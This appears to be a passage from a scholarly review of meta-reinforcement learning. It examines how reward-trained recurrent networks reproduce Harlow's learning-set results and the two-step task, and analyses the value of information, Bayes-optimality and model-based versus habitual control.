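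Miller and colleagues suggested that the rats showed so little model-free behaviour because they had far more training than people get in a single session. This is the opposite of what one would expect from lever-pressing experiments, where long practice is the standard way to turn a goal-directed action into a habit. *The Importance of Common Currency Tasks in Translational Psychiatry* proposes varying the hours of training until rats and people show the same share of model-free choice, so that results carry over more safely between species. That would make the two groups comparable, but it would not show whether the extra training had made the rats better planners or taught them a response that made planning unnecessary.

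## What networks trained by reward did in the two tasks

Researchers can control a simulated network's whole history, which they can't do with a monkey or a rat, so simulations are a good way to test what reward training can produce by itself. Wang and colleagues simulated Harlow's task and the two-step task in 2016 and published revised versions of both in 2018. In each case they trained the networks with the actor-critic method and froze the weights before testing.

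### Harlow's task on a screen

The network faced a simulated computer screen of 84 by 84 pixels instead of objects on a tray. Two actions turned its view left or right by about 4.4 degrees, with a little momentum, and a third did nothing. Each trial began with a small cross on a blank screen. The network earned a reward of 0.2 by bringing the cross to the centre of its view and holding it there for four time steps. Two photographs then appeared, one on each side, and the network chose one by turning until that photograph was within 7 degrees of the centre of its view. The correct photograph gave a reward of 1 and the incorrect one −1. Both photographs then vanished, and the cross came back ten time steps later. The network could also turn away from the screen, which covered only 65 of the 360 degrees around it.

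The photographs came from ImageNet, a large public collection of images. For each episode, the program picked two at random from a set of 1,000 and made one the correct choice for the whole episode, while the side each appeared on varied from trial to trial. An episode had up to ten trials in 2016 and up to six in 2018, as in most of Harlow's problems. For testing, the researchers used another 1,000 photographs that had never appeared in training and so were unfamiliar, as Harlow's objects were. The training photographs were familiar by then, because the 2018 networks had trained for about 100,000 episodes on each of 32 parallel copies of the task, or 3.2 million in all, and each photograph had come up in about 6,400 of them.

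The pixels first passed through two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The output then went to the LSTM memory, along with the last action and reward. In 2016 the researchers compared a network with one LSTM layer to a stacked network, in which one LSTM layer feeds another. The stacked design came from navigation work by Mirowski and colleagues, who trained it to find a goal that moved to a new place in each episode. Their network took about 100 steps to reach the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits. A network without memory, which received only the current image, got no faster on later visits.

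Networks that mastered the Harlow simulation behaved much like Harlow's monkeys after long practice. They chose at chance on the first trial, then picked the right photograph almost every time, whichever one they had tried first. The highest expected reward from the photographs in a ten-trial episode was 9, because the first choice was worth 0 on average and each of the other nine could earn 1. Experienced monkeys usually do better after a wrong first choice than after a correct one, but the networks performed too close to the maximum for such a difference to show.

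DeepMind's public summary described the 2018 simulations as virtual recreations of six experiments. The simulation of Harlow's task reproduced the order of events more closely than the animal's situation. A monkey that chose wrongly found an empty well, while the network lost a point. This probably made learning easier, because the reward input is 0 on most time steps and a wrong choice that also gave 0 would have been harder to tell apart from no outcome. The network also received a small reward for looking at the cross, which gave it something to learn from before it had linked the photographs to reward.

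### How often training failed

Most of the networks never reached ceiling performance. In 2016 Wang and colleagues first searched for good training settings, then trained 100 networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the random choices made during training. At the best settings, 43% of the stacked networks performed at ceiling, compared with 26% of the single-layer ones. The published plot of reward during training averages the best 40 of the 100 seeds, and the plot of accuracy from trial to trial comes from one stacked network.

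In 2018 Wang and colleagues trained 50 networks with settings from the earlier work, and 14 of them (28%) reached maximal performance. The networks had a single layer of 256 LSTM units, so the result agrees with the earlier 26%. The published learning curves average only the 14 successful networks. According to a note on statistics in the same paper, every network could reach full performance with training, which conflicts with this count.

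Successful networks also varied widely in how long they took to learn. At first they scored 0%, below the score for choosing randomly between the photographs, because they had to learn to keep facing the screen, hold the cross in view and make sense of the images. They needed a median of 3,413 episodes to get past this stage (range 1,810 to 29,080), and a median of 4,875 more to go from chance to maximal performance (range 1,500 to 82,760).

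To draw one curve from such different histories, the researchers found the points at which each network rose above chance and neared the ceiling, then averaged the networks at matching fractions of the way between those two points. The resulting figure resembles Harlow's in how accuracy rises within a problem, early and late in training. It cannot show that networks and monkeys form a learning set at a similar pace, and they clearly do not, since Harlow's monkeys needed only 344 pairs of objects. Part of the gap arises because a monkey starts with a working visual system and some practice at moving objects, so it is reasonable to leave out the networks' early phase.

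The failures matter more for the theory. All 50 networks had the same architecture, learning procedure and family of tasks, the three conditions that Wang and colleagues regard as sufficient for meta-RL. With these settings and this much training, about a quarter of them achieved one-trial learning. Some of the others may have got stuck on learning to see and turn before they reached the rule, in which case we could infer little about learning sets from the low success rate. Even so, the curves show what a successful solution looks like and give no reason to expect reward training to find it reliably.

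### Photographs that changed on every trial

A network can solve the standard task by remembering only which photograph it chose and whether that choice was rewarded. Wang and colleagues wanted evidence that their network did more than this by assigning the two photographs to two roles, rewarded and unrewarded, as Harlow's task is supposed to require. They therefore trained the same model on a variant in which the unrewarded photograph was new on every trial. After training, accuracy was again at chance on the first trial and near ceiling on the rest. They report this result in one sentence, without showing the data.

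The variant rules out one shortcut. If the network chooses wrongly on trial 1, the right photograph, which it has seen but not chosen, appears beside a new one on trial 2, so avoiding the photograph that failed no longer helps. But the change creates another shortcut, because the right photograph is now the only one that ever comes back. A network that always chose the photograph it had seen before would be correct on every trial from the second on, without using information about reward. The researchers trained their network on the variant itself, so it could have learned this shortcut. For the same reason, we can learn little from the control about what a network trained on the standard task does.

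A harder version ruled out the second shortcut. Again only one photograph recurred, but the program decided at random for each episode whether that photograph was the one to choose or the one to avoid, so always choosing the familiar photograph would be right only half the time. If the network chooses photograph A over photograph B on trial 1 and gets a reward, B must be the wrong one. If A returns on trial 2, the network should choose it again. If B returns, the network should choose the new photograph beside it, although it has never tried B. Wang and colleagues reported in 2016 that the same kind of network solved this version, citing work they had presented elsewhere, but they gave no figures.

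In the experiment by Lockhart, Parks and Davenport, experienced monkeys fell to chance on trial 2 when the object they had chosen disappeared and the unchosen one stayed. The network succeeded on the harder version, but it had practised on this kind of problem and the monkeys had not, so its success doesn't show that it reasons better. A fairer comparison would train a network only on the standard task, freeze its weights, and then, after the first trial, replace the photograph it had chosen.

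### The two-step task

The 2018 simulation followed the version of the two-step task that Miller, Botvinick and Brody had designed for rats. After a fixation step, the network chose left or right. Left led to state S₁ with probability 0.8 and to S₂ with probability 0.2, and right did the reverse. These transition probabilities were the same in every episode of training and testing. The network made no second choice. One state gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and before each trial there was a 2.5% chance that the two would switch, or about once every 40 trials. The network lost a point for a response that the task did not allow, such as going left when it called for fixation.

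The network had 48 LSTM units and received the current state as a code rather than as pixels. Wang and colleagues trained it for 10,000 episodes of 100 trials and tested it on 300 new episodes with the weights frozen. They repeated this procedure eight times with different random seeds. They report no failures in this task, unlike in Harlow's.

The 2016 version was simpler. Common transitions had a probability of 0.75, each episode lasted only ten trials, and the better state stayed the same throughout. Wang and colleagues chose the design to give model-based control a larger advantage than it has in Daw and colleagues' original task. In the 2018 version, the better first choice leads to a reward with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74 and the worse one with probability 0.26, a difference of 0.48. The last column of this table gives the same difference for the other versions.

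| Version | Common transition | Chance of reward after the first choice | How the chances change | Advantage of the better first choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, 2011 | 70% | 25% to 75% for each of four options | slight drift on every trial | at most 0.20 |
| Rats, 2017 | 80% | 80% or 20% | unpredictable swaps | 0.36 |
| Network, 2016 | 75% | 90% or 10% | fixed for ten trials | 0.40 |
| Network, 2018 | 80% | 90% or 10% | 2.5% chance of a swap per trial | 0.48 |

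The frozen networks showed the model-based signature in both versions. In 2018 the researchers also applied Miller and colleagues' regression on several past trials, and the networks' weights, like the rats', had the pattern of a planner. Slow model-free learning is therefore an unlikely source of the signature. Wang and colleagues also fitted rival strategies to the choices, which is relevant to whether the pattern requires planning.

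### Prediction errors in the network

Daw and colleagues had found model-based prediction errors in the human striatum, so Wang and colleagues looked for them in the network. They computed the network's prediction errors from its own value estimates and compared them with the errors that two reference algorithms would have made on the same sequence of trials. One was SARSA(0), Daw and colleagues' model-free learner with λ set to 0. The other was a planner that was given the structure of the task. It continually updated the probability p that S₁ was currently the better state, and calculated the expected reward as 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p) in S₁ and 0.1p + 0.9(1 − p) in S₂.

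The two algorithms differ most after a switch. Suppose p is 0.9, so that the planner expects a reward of only 0.18 in S₂. The agent then visits S₁ and gets nothing. By Bayes' rule the belief falls to

p = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 0.5.

If we ignore the small chance of a switch between trials, a second unrewarded visit to S₁ lowers the planner's probability that S₁ is the better state to 0.1. The planner's estimated chance of reward in S₂ is now 0.82, even though it has not visited S₂ in the meantime, so a reward there produces a prediction error of only 0.18. The model-free learner's stored value for S₂ has not changed. If that value is 0.18, the same reward produces an error of 0.82.

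The planner's errors and the model-free errors are still correlated, because both algorithms predict more reward where rewards have been frequent. To account for this, the researchers first regressed the network's errors on the planner's, which explained 89% of the variance. They then removed from the model-free errors everything that the planner's errors could predict, and tested whether the remainder was related to the network's errors. It explained effectively none of their variance (r² = 5.8 × 10⁻⁷). If the network had mixed the two kinds of control, its errors should have correlated with the remainder. As a check, the researchers also ran a regression that included both sets of errors.

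These figures come from 30 test episodes run by one of the eight networks. Wang and colleagues state that other runs gave very similar patterns wherever they analysed a single network in detail, but they do not report how much the 0.89 varied between runs. The reference planner tracked which of two conditions the task was in, so it did not have to estimate each state's odds of reward from scratch. Close agreement with it shows that the network's value estimates reflect the hidden condition, but is weaker evidence that the network works out where each action leads.

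In Daw and colleagues' study, participants' choices and ventral striatal signals both reflected a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, whereas the network's choices and prediction errors were purely model-based. In this respect the network is much more like Miller and colleagues' rats than like people. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it differs from people in this way.

Several features of the simulation could explain why the network behaved differently from people. The network had a million training trials, about 5,000 times the 201 that each participant had. The better first choice was worth more than twice as much to the network as it could be to a person, and the network had no second choice to learn about. People may also have misunderstood their instructions, as Feher da Silva and Hare's results suggest. Or people may have a separate model-free system that the simulation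 leaves out. Wang and colleagues list the evidence for two coexisting systems as an open question for their theory.

### What "reward training alone" included

The networks trained without correct answers or a model of the task, but the researchers still supplied a good deal besides the reward.

The loss included the entropy bonus for varied choices, with a weight of 0.05 in the two-step simulation and 0.001 in the Harlow simulation. Every run in both tasks had the bonus, so the results can't show how much it contributed. The bonus for a given spread of choices is the same whether or not the network can already predict the options' outcomes, so it is not a reward for information.

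The network also received its previous action and reward as inputs. It needed the action input because the program draws each action at random, so the network would otherwise have to infer from later events what it had just done. In the two-step task, the inputs together included the three facts researchers use to compute the model-based signature: the first choice, the state that followed and the reward. The exact form of the reward input seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues also tested a modified model with separate LSTMs for choosing actions and estimating value, in which the action-choosing LSTM received the prediction error instead of the reward. They found comparable behaviour on all the earlier simulations, including the Harlow and two-step tasks.

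In 2016 the researchers searched for a learning rate and discount factor for each of the two tasks. In 2018 they made only small adjustments to such settings, to help the networks learn the tasks reliably and not to match animal data, which makes the resemblance in behaviour more impressive. The program reset the memory between episodes, so the network never had to detect that a new problem had begun.

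The designers' most important contribution was the family of tasks. *Procedural generation of meta-reinforcement learning tasks* (Miconi, 2023) makes this easy to see by writing a family of tasks as a set of states, transitions and reward rules, in which some entries are constants and others are variables. The program draws new values for the variables in every episode. In Miconi's description of the 2016 two-step task, the only variable is which second-stage state gives reward more often, and the transition probabilities are constants. His version of Harlow's task shows the objects one at a time, and the agent must select the right one and ignore the other. Its variables are the appearances of the two objects.

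The outer loop can store whatever is constant across episodes in the weights during training, which leaves the inner loop, running in the network's activity, to find out only what varies. In the two-step task, the network therefore did not have to discover during testing that left usually leads to S₁, because a million training trials had already built that into its weights. Daw and colleagues' participants had to learn which option led where within a single session. When a network with frozen weights responds correctly to a rare transition, part of what looks like quick reasoning is knowledge acquired in training.

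Miconi wrote the notation to generate new families of tasks at random. One draw was a choice between two actions in a single state, much like a bandit. Another required the agent to pick up a "key" before a "door" would give a reward. Training networks on many such families would show how far the results in Harlow's task and the two-step task depend on families that researchers picked by hand.

### A network that rewrites its own connections

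The Harlow result does not depend on LSTM units or on one laboratory's code. In *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Self-Modifying Networks*, Chalvidal, Serre and VanRullen (2022) reproduced one-trial learning in a simplified version of the task with a very different kind of network, which had a single layer of 20 units plus small fixed networks for input and output.

Chalvidal and colleagues reversed Wang and colleagues' arrangement of fixed weights and changing activity. Their layer keeps no activity from one time step to the next, and what persists is its matrix of connection weights, W, which the network changes as it goes. At each step it starts from a pattern of activity v that encodes the current view, the last action and the last reward. It then alternates between two operations, here in simplified form:

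read: v ← σ(W·v)
write: W ← W + α ∘ (v·vᵀ)

The read operation passes the activity through the current weights W and a squashing function σ. The write operation strengthens or weakens the connection between each pair of units according to how active both are, scaled by that connection's plasticity coefficient in α. Reward training in the outer loop sets α, the input and output networks, and some numbers that weight earlier results in the repeated updates. These then stay fixed, and all learning within an episode takes place in W.

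The task was much simpler than the one with photographs. The agent moved left and right along a line of 17 positions and saw eight of them at a time. It had to reach a fixation point, which gave a reward of 0.2, and then choose between two numbers, one three positions to each side. One number gave a reward of 1 and the other −1, and their sides varied randomly across five trials. The network solved the task perfectly, taking about 35 steps on average for the five trials. When Chalvidal and colleagues allowed it only one round of reading and writing per step, or removed the trainable plasticity coefficients, its performance fell short of the optimum.

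Within an episode, the weights W changed most when the network received a reward or a penalty. They then moved towards one of two configurations, depending on whether the first guess had been right or wrong. Different episodes ended with different weights that worked equally well.

This replication is limited because the program drew the numbers from the integers 0 to 10, so the network saw the same few items repeatedly and none could be unfamiliar in the way Harlow's objects were. The network still had to learn which number was right in every episode, since the program reassigned the rewards each time. The network resembles Riopelle's monkeys that learned every combination of only four objects, though those monkeys also went on to do well on new objects. The result also bears on the theory of the brain, because if quick learning in Harlow's task can come from fast changes in connections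 as well as from activity, we can't tell from a monkey's choices which of the two its prefrontal cortex uses.

### Remembering earlier problems

Monkeys can remember the solutions to old problems for at least a day, but the 2016 and 2018 networks could not, because their memory was reset at the start of each episode. *Been There, Done That* (Ritter, Wang and colleagues, 2018) added a second memory to correct this. Some of the same researchers worked on both projects, so the paper is an extension of the original work, not an independent check of it.

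At the end of each task, their network stores its LSTM state in a kind of dictionary, filed under a cue that identifies the task. When a similar cue appears later, the network retrieves the stored state c_ep and adds it to the current one:

cₜ = iₜ ∘ c_in + fₜ ∘ cₜ₋₁ + rₜ ∘ c_ep

Here c_in is the new input, and the gates i and f work as in an ordinary LSTM. The new gate r controls how much of the old state the network restores. Performance fell to chance in a simpler design that passed the retrieved state to the network as an extra input, so reward training did not make up for a poor choice of memory design.

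Ritter and colleagues first tested the network on recurring bandit problems. Each problem had ten arms, one of which gave a reward with probability 0.9 and the others with probability 0.1, and a handwritten character served as its cue. The character was drawn differently each time, so the network could not rely on an exact match. With its weights frozen, the network lost less and less reward each time a problem came back. It did about as well as standard bandit algorithms the first time a problem appeared and better after a few repeats, because those algorithms had no memory of the earlier rounds. The network without the second memory did not improve with repetition.

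The next experiment used a two-step task with reminders, modeled on an experiment with people by Vikbladh and colleagues. The better and worse states swapped with a probability of 10% on each trial. Before its first choice on half the trials, the network saw a cue from the second stage of an earlier trial. If it then reached the same state as on that earlier trial, it always got the same outcome; otherwise, the current odds applied.

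If the cue belongs to a trial on which the network chose left, reached S₂ by a rare transition and won, an agent that only repeats rewarded actions will go left again. An agent that uses the transition structure will go right, because right usually leads to S₂, where it can win again. Ritter and colleagues called these strategies episodic model-free and episodic model-based control. They called the usual strategies, which learn from recent trials in general, incremental.

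A model fitted to the trained network's choices gave each of the four strategies its own weight. On trials without a cue, the choices reflected both incremental model-free and incremental model-based control. On trials with a cue, they also reflected episodic model-based control, but not episodic model-free control. Vikbladh and colleagues had found the same combination in people. The network with the second memory earned more reward than the one without it.

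The model-free control is surprising because the 2018 simulation gave purely model-based results. Ritter and colleagues don't explain the difference. Their task switched its odds four times as often, and their network had an extra memory to manage, either of which might matter. The analyses also differed, since one fitted weights for whole strategies and the other compared prediction errors. Still, the finding weakens the argument that a mixture of the two patterns in people's choices must come from two separate learning systems, because a single reward procedure trained this network as a whole and its choices also looked like a mixture.

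Ritter and colleagues also recorded how far the new gate opened. It opened most at the first choice, and more on trials with a cue, which makes sense because there was nothing useful to retrieve on the other trials. On cued trials it opened slightly more when the network went on to choose correctly (0.365 on average) than when it chose wrongly (0.358). The difference was highly statistically significant but tiny, and the researchers concluded that other processes probably help determine when the network uses its old memories.

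## How much information there was to seek in each task

Ritter and colleagues' network could open its memory gate without giving up any reward. A network can show that it will give up reward for information only in a task where the more informative option yields less reward at first, and the task's rules determine whether such an option exists. Wang and colleagues don't report the value of information (VoI) for Harlow's task or the two-step task, so this section calculates it from the published task settings and the definition of VoI given earlier, ignoring discounting until it starts to matter.

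### Harlow's task

In each six-trial problem of the 2018 simulation, one photograph is worth 1 and the other −1. At the start, nothing indicates which is which, so each has an expected reward of 0. The outcome of the first choice reveals the value of both photographs, whichever one the network chooses.

With five trials left, a network that knows the right photograph can earn 5. A network that still doesn't know has to guess again, for an expected reward of 0, and can then earn 4. The VoI of the network's first choice is therefore 5 − 4 = 1, whichever photograph it chooses. From trial 2 onwards, the VoI is 0 for both photographs because there is nothing left to find out. The result is similar for a monkey if we count food as 1 and an empty well as 0. Each object then has an expected reward of 0.5 on trial 1 and a VoI of 0.5.

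The network could also earn 0 on the trial by turning away from the screen instead of choosing, so it gives up no expected reward by choosing an object to find out which one is rewarded.

### The two-step task as Wang and colleagues simulated it

In the two-step simulation the transition probabilities never change, so the only thing to find out is which state is currently the better one, with a 0.9 chance of reward against 0.1 for the other. Suppose that the network starts with a belief of 0.5 that S₁ is better. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by the probability of the outcome under it, and then rescales the two products so that they sum to 1. One visit can end in four ways:

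| State visited | Outcome | Probability if S₁ is better | Probability if S₂ is better | New belief that S₁ is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S₁ | reward | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| S₁ | nothing | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| S₂ | reward | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| S₂ | nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

In the two-step task, the network's first choice affects which state it reaches, but not how much it can expect to learn there about which state is better. If it starts with a belief of 0.5 that S₁ is better, a visit to either state moves that belief to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal probability. More generally, if the starting belief is p, evidence for S₁ appears in either state with probability 0.9p + 0.1(1 − p). That evidence multiplies the odds that S₁ is better by nine, while evidence for S₂ divides them by nine.

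What the network learns is again valuable. The 2.5% chance of a swap before the next trial reduces a belief of 0.9 to 0.88, so the better first choice brings a reward with probability 0.88 × 0.74 + 0.12 × 0.26 = 0.68, compared with 0.50 for an agent that has seen no outcomes. But the network gets this benefit whether it goes left or right. The same holds for Miller and colleagues' rats, except that each outcome changed the odds by a factor of four instead of nine.

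Neither simulation contains a trade-off between reward and information. In both, an agent can earn as much as possible by keeping track of what it has seen and always choosing the option with the higher immediate expected reward. Wang and colleagues noted in 2016 that a network could do the same in their two-armed bandits whose reward probabilities summed to 1.

The networks' success in these tasks is good evidence that they used information, but it can't show that they would have given up reward to get it. Training could teach them to do that by crediting an early choice with rewards on later trials. Their success doesn't test this effect, because training that credited each choice only with the reward on its own trial would have favoured the same choices.

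### The original two-step task

The version that people played in 2011 is different, because the reward probabilities of its four second-stage options drifted separately. A win on one blue option gave no information about the other blue option or either pink one. Each probability also changed by a small random amount on every trial, typically drifting by about 0.025 × √25 = 0.125 over 25 trials, so what a participant knew about an untried option went out of date. Choosing an option they had not tried for a while could therefore give more information than choosing the current favourite, but a lower expected reward, so this version does contain a trade-off between information and reward.

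The trade-off between seeking information and seeking reward is weak because a single outcome gives little information. Suppose a participant knows only that an option's chance of reward lies between 0.25 and 0.75, with all values equally likely. The best estimate is 0.5. A win raises it to 0.54 and a loss lowers it to 0.46, whereas in the simulation one outcome moved the belief from 0.5 to 0.9 or 0.1. If another option in the same state is known to pay off 60% of the time, the untried option has to win three times in a row to raise its estimate above that, to 0.605. Each try costs a tenth of a win on average, or 2 pence, and three wins in a row happen only about one time in six. The first-stage choice matters even less, since it only partly determines which state follows.

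The usual analysis would miss such exploration anyway, because stay probabilities depend on the last transition and reward, and the hybrid model has no term for how uncertain an option is. If a participant switched to B to check on the blue options, the model would treat the choice as noise. Neither of Wang and colleagues' simulations used drifting rewards, so they don't show how a network would handle even this weak trade-off.

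### Adding a safe object

A small change would make Harlow's task a much stronger test of information seeking. The two unknown photographs, worth 1 and −1, would stay, and a third object would be added that looks the same in every problem and always gives a known reward s, between 0 and 1. Choosing this safe object would reveal nothing about the other two.

In a six-trial problem, an agent that always takes the safe object earns 6s. An agent that starts by testing an unknown photograph earns 0 on average on trial 1 and 1 on each of the other five trials, because one outcome identifies both photographs. Testing therefore earns more if 5 > 6s, or s < 5/6 (about 0.83). At s = 0.7, the agent that tests gives up 0.7 on the first trial but earns 5 in total instead of 4.2. With n trials left, the threshold is (n − 1)/n, so it falls to 0.5 with two trials left and to 0 on the last trial, when information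 has no further use.

Discounting lowers the threshold. If the agent gives a reward on the next trial a weight d, a reward two trials ahead a weight d², and so on, then testing pays when

s < (d + d² + d³ + d⁴ + d⁵) / (1 + d + d² + d³ + d⁴ + d⁵).

With d = 1 this gives 5/6 again. When d is small, the threshold is close to d. The 2018 Harlow simulation used a discount factor of 0.91 per step, and Wang and colleagues reported in 2016 that a network performing perfectly needed 20 to 30 steps per trial. If the discount applies at every step, the next trial's reward has a weight between 0.91³⁰ ≈ 0.06 and 0.91²⁰ ≈ 0.15.

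That assumption may be too severe. The network repeated each action for four time steps, so it may have discounted once per decision. If the 20 to 30 steps are time steps, each trial had five to seven and a half decisions. The minimum durations support that reading, since holding the cross takes 4 time steps, choosing a photograph 12 and the pause between trials 10, for a total of 26.

| Discounting | Weight of the next trial's reward | Testing pays if s is below |
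|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.83 |
| 0.91 per decision, 5 decisions per trial | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| 0.91 per decision, 7.5 decisions per trial | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.91 per step, 20 steps per trial | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.91 per step, 30 steps per trial | 0.06 | 0.06 |

At s = 0.5, an agent that tests a photograph earns 5 per problem and one that plays safe earns 3. But under the harsher discounting, training would favour playing safe, even though it earns two points less per problem. Taking the safe object would therefore not show that a network couldn't learn to seek information. By contrast, in the 2016 bandit whose network gave up reward to pull an informative arm, each trial lasted a single step, and the next reward kept 80% of its weight.

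The value of s would also have to vary between problems, and the network would have to receive it in advance. Otherwise the outer loop could store the best opening.

### Why reward training could favour information

*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a Bayesian explanation of why training can favour gathering information without any bonus for it. Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick also worked on this analysis, so it comes partly from the team behind the original theory. Training draws a task θ from a family with probability P(θ), but the network is never told which task it has been given. It has only its history h, the observations, actions and rewards so far in the episode. Its best strategy is to choose actions that work well on average across the tasks that could have produced this history.

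That average weights the tasks as Bayes' rule would. S₁ is the better state in nine-tenths of the two-step training episodes that began with a visit to S₁ and a reward. A network that learns what works best across these episodes will act as if it assigned a probability of 0.9 to S₁ being better, even if it never applies Bayes' rule. Ortega and colleagues call this *amortised* inference, because training does the work in advance and the network only has to use the result.

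For a sequence of choices, the best policy must also take account of later rewards. The value of taking action a after history h is

Q(a|h) = Σₒ P(o|h,a) [r + maxₐ′ Q(a′|h,a,o)],

where o is the outcome and r the reward it brings. P(o|h,a) averages over the tasks that are still possible, weighting each by its probability given h. The maximum is what the agent can expect to earn once it has seen o, which is the quantity W(b(a,o)) in the definition of VoI. Rearranging the terms gives

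Q(a|h) = immediate expected reward of a + VoI(a) + W(b).

Since W(b) is the same for every action, the best action has the highest sum of immediate reward and VoI. Statisticians call a policy that always takes this action *Bayes-optimal*. In Harlow's task and the two-step simulation, VoI is equal across the options, so the Bayes-optimal policy takes the option with the higher immediate reward. In the safe-object variant, it gives the thresholds above. Discounting multiplies the later terms by a factor below 1, so a policy can be optimal for its discount factor and still pass up information that would raise its total reward.

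Agents can also explore without weighing VoI. Thompson sampling picks one hypothesis at random, according to its current probability, and takes the action that would be best if that hypothesis were true. In the safe-object variant, one of the unknown photographs gives a reward of 1 under either hypothesis, so a Thompson sampler would test a photograph even if s were 0.95, and even on the last trial. Ortega and colleagues show that a network can learn Thompson sampling too, but its training needs an expert policy that already knows the best action in each task. Training on reward uses no expert, and its optimum is the Bayes-optimal policy. The safe-object variant could separate the two strategies, because only a network that weighs the information against the reward it would give up would move to the safe object as s rises or the trials run out.

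Training on expected reward also ignores how much the reward varies, as Ortega and colleagues point out, whereas a monkey may dislike the chance of an empty well. Such a monkey might choose the safe object at an s well below 5/6 even if it understood what a test would teach it. To use the variant with animals, researchers would have to measure the animals' attitude to risk separately, for example with objects that give rewards by chance and reveal nothing useful for later choices.

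### How close trained networks come to the optimum

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) compared trained networks with exact solutions on ten prediction tasks and four bandit problems. Each bandit problem had two arms and 20 trials, and the Gittins index gives the optimal choice. The bandit networks had 256 LSTM units and trained for 100 million steps with a discount factor of 0.95.

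In these bandits, the network can learn more from one arm than from another. Suppose that every reward probability between 0 and 1 was equally likely for each arm at the start, and that the network has won once and lost once on the left arm and has never tried the right arm. Both arms now have an expected reward of 0.5, so an agent that considers only immediate reward would be indifferent between them. If the network pulls the left arm, it can expect 0.55 from the pull after that, compared with 0.583 if it pulls the right arm. This is because a win on the right arm would raise its estimate to 0.67, while a win on the left arm would raise that arm's estimate only to 0.6.

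Across ten training runs for each task, the trained networks collected almost exactly as much reward as the optimal agent. This is much better evidence for information-seeking than success in Harlow's task or the two-step task, because a good agent in the bandit tasks sometimes has to pull an arm to learn about it. However, Mikulik and colleagues compared the bandit agents by the rewards they collected, since several policies can be equally good. The untried arm in the example has an advantage of only 0.033 on the next pull, so a network could get some of these choices wrong with little effect on its score.

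Mikulik and colleagues also looked for the optimal agent's beliefs in the networks' memory. In a bandit where each pull wins or loses, the optimal agent needs to track only the number of wins and losses on each arm. They trained a separate small network to translate between these counts and the LSTM's state, and checked whether the translated state led to the right choices. The optimal agent closely matched the network's performance when given states translated from the LSTM. Translation in the other direction often worked less well, probably because the LSTM distinguished some histories that the optimal agent treats as equivalent, such as heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads in a coin-prediction task. Similar states alone are weaker evidence, because in the bandits even untrained networks had states that translated well. An untrained recurrent network tends to give every history its own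 pattern of activity, and a translator can recover the counts from that.

According to Mikulik and colleagues, the close match requires that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it. Feed-forward networks that saw only the last few trials did much worse. Ortega and colleagues call convergence to the optimum "a very strong assumption". In *Meta-learned models of cognition*, Binz, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024), including Wang and Botvinick, say they know of no theorem that guarantees it, though they find the practical results encouraging.

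The condition matters because most of Wang and colleagues' Harlow networks never reached maximal performance, and their 2016 bandit network performed worse than the Gittins index. That network had trained for only 2 million trials, in episodes five times as long as Mikulik and colleagues'. It is therefore better to treat Bayes-optimality as the limit that successful training approaches than as a description of any network trained by reward.

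### Whose family of tasks?

Binz and colleagues argue that psychologists can use fully trained networks as models of ideal learners, in place of Bayesian models built by hand. They distinguish this from studying how animals come to learn better, for which they cite Harlow. The optimality result supports using networks as ideal learners, but it gives little support to the claim that dopamine brings a real prefrontal cortex to the same endpoint, because it doesn't account for how long learning takes or the chance that it fails.

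Critics of Bayesian models, as Binz and colleagues report, also object that Bayesian inference is a standard for good reasoning only in a "small world", where the agent knows all the options, outcomes and probabilities, and that few problems that interest psychologists are like that. Binz and colleagues reply that a network needs only examples, which could come from real decisions, so nobody has to write down the probabilities. This solves the practical problem of building the model, but someone still has to choose the family of tasks that supplies the examples, and the network becomes optimal for that family.

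Choosing the family of tasks is easy in the simulations, because researchers wrote the rules. Nobody knows what family Harlow's monkeys expected, and it may have affected their mistakes. One mistake was trying the other object after finding food, which taught them nothing useful in his task. Outside the laboratory, a place an animal has not searched may hold more food than the one it has just emptied. A monkey whose expectations came from such places could find it worth losing one piece of food to look under the other object, and its error would be a reasonable choice for that environment. Harlow's data don't show whether this explanation is right.

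The task family also includes the length of the training episodes. Mikulik and colleagues' networks trained on 20 steps and still did well in tests of 30. But *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023), a study of networks that predict sequences, found that all its models got worse as sequences grew longer than those in training, though LSTM-based networks declined least.

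Problem length also matters for information-seeking because it determines how long an agent can use what it learns. Suppose a network trains without discounting on six-trial problems with a safe object. At s = 0.9 it should learn to take the safe object, which earns 5.4 against 5 for testing a photograph. In a 60-trial problem, testing would earn 59 and taking the safe object only 54. Suppose also that a counter on the screen had always shown 6 at the start of training problems and now showed 60. A network that weighed the value of information against the reward given up to get it, at the time of choice, should then test a photograph, while one that had only stored the best first choice for each value of s would still take the safe object.

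## Whether two-step choices show planning or a learned response to an inferred state

A network that has stored the best first choice for each value of the safe object behaves like one that weighs information against reward, as long as problems keep their usual length. The two-step task has a similar ambiguity. An agent may show the model-based signature because it works out where each choice leads, or because long training has taught it which choice is more likely to be rewarded in each of the task's hidden conditions. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits*, described two strategies that rely on such learned responses and simulated them alongside ordinary model-free learning and planning.

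### What a more rewarding task changes

Planning brings almost no advantage in the original two-step task. When Akam and colleagues tuned simulated agents to maximize reward, the planner was rewarded on 55.7% of trials and a model-free learner on 55.8%. An agent that chose at random at the first stage and learned only at the second did not do significantly worse than either. Animals tolerate such weak incentives less readily than people do, and often resort to always choosing the same option. Akam and colleagues therefore studied a reduced version much like the one Miller and colleagues gave to rats. It had the same 80% and 20% probabilities for transitions and rewards, but the reward probabilities swapped every 50 trials. In this version, the planner was rewarded on 64.9% of trials and the model-free learner on 59.4%.

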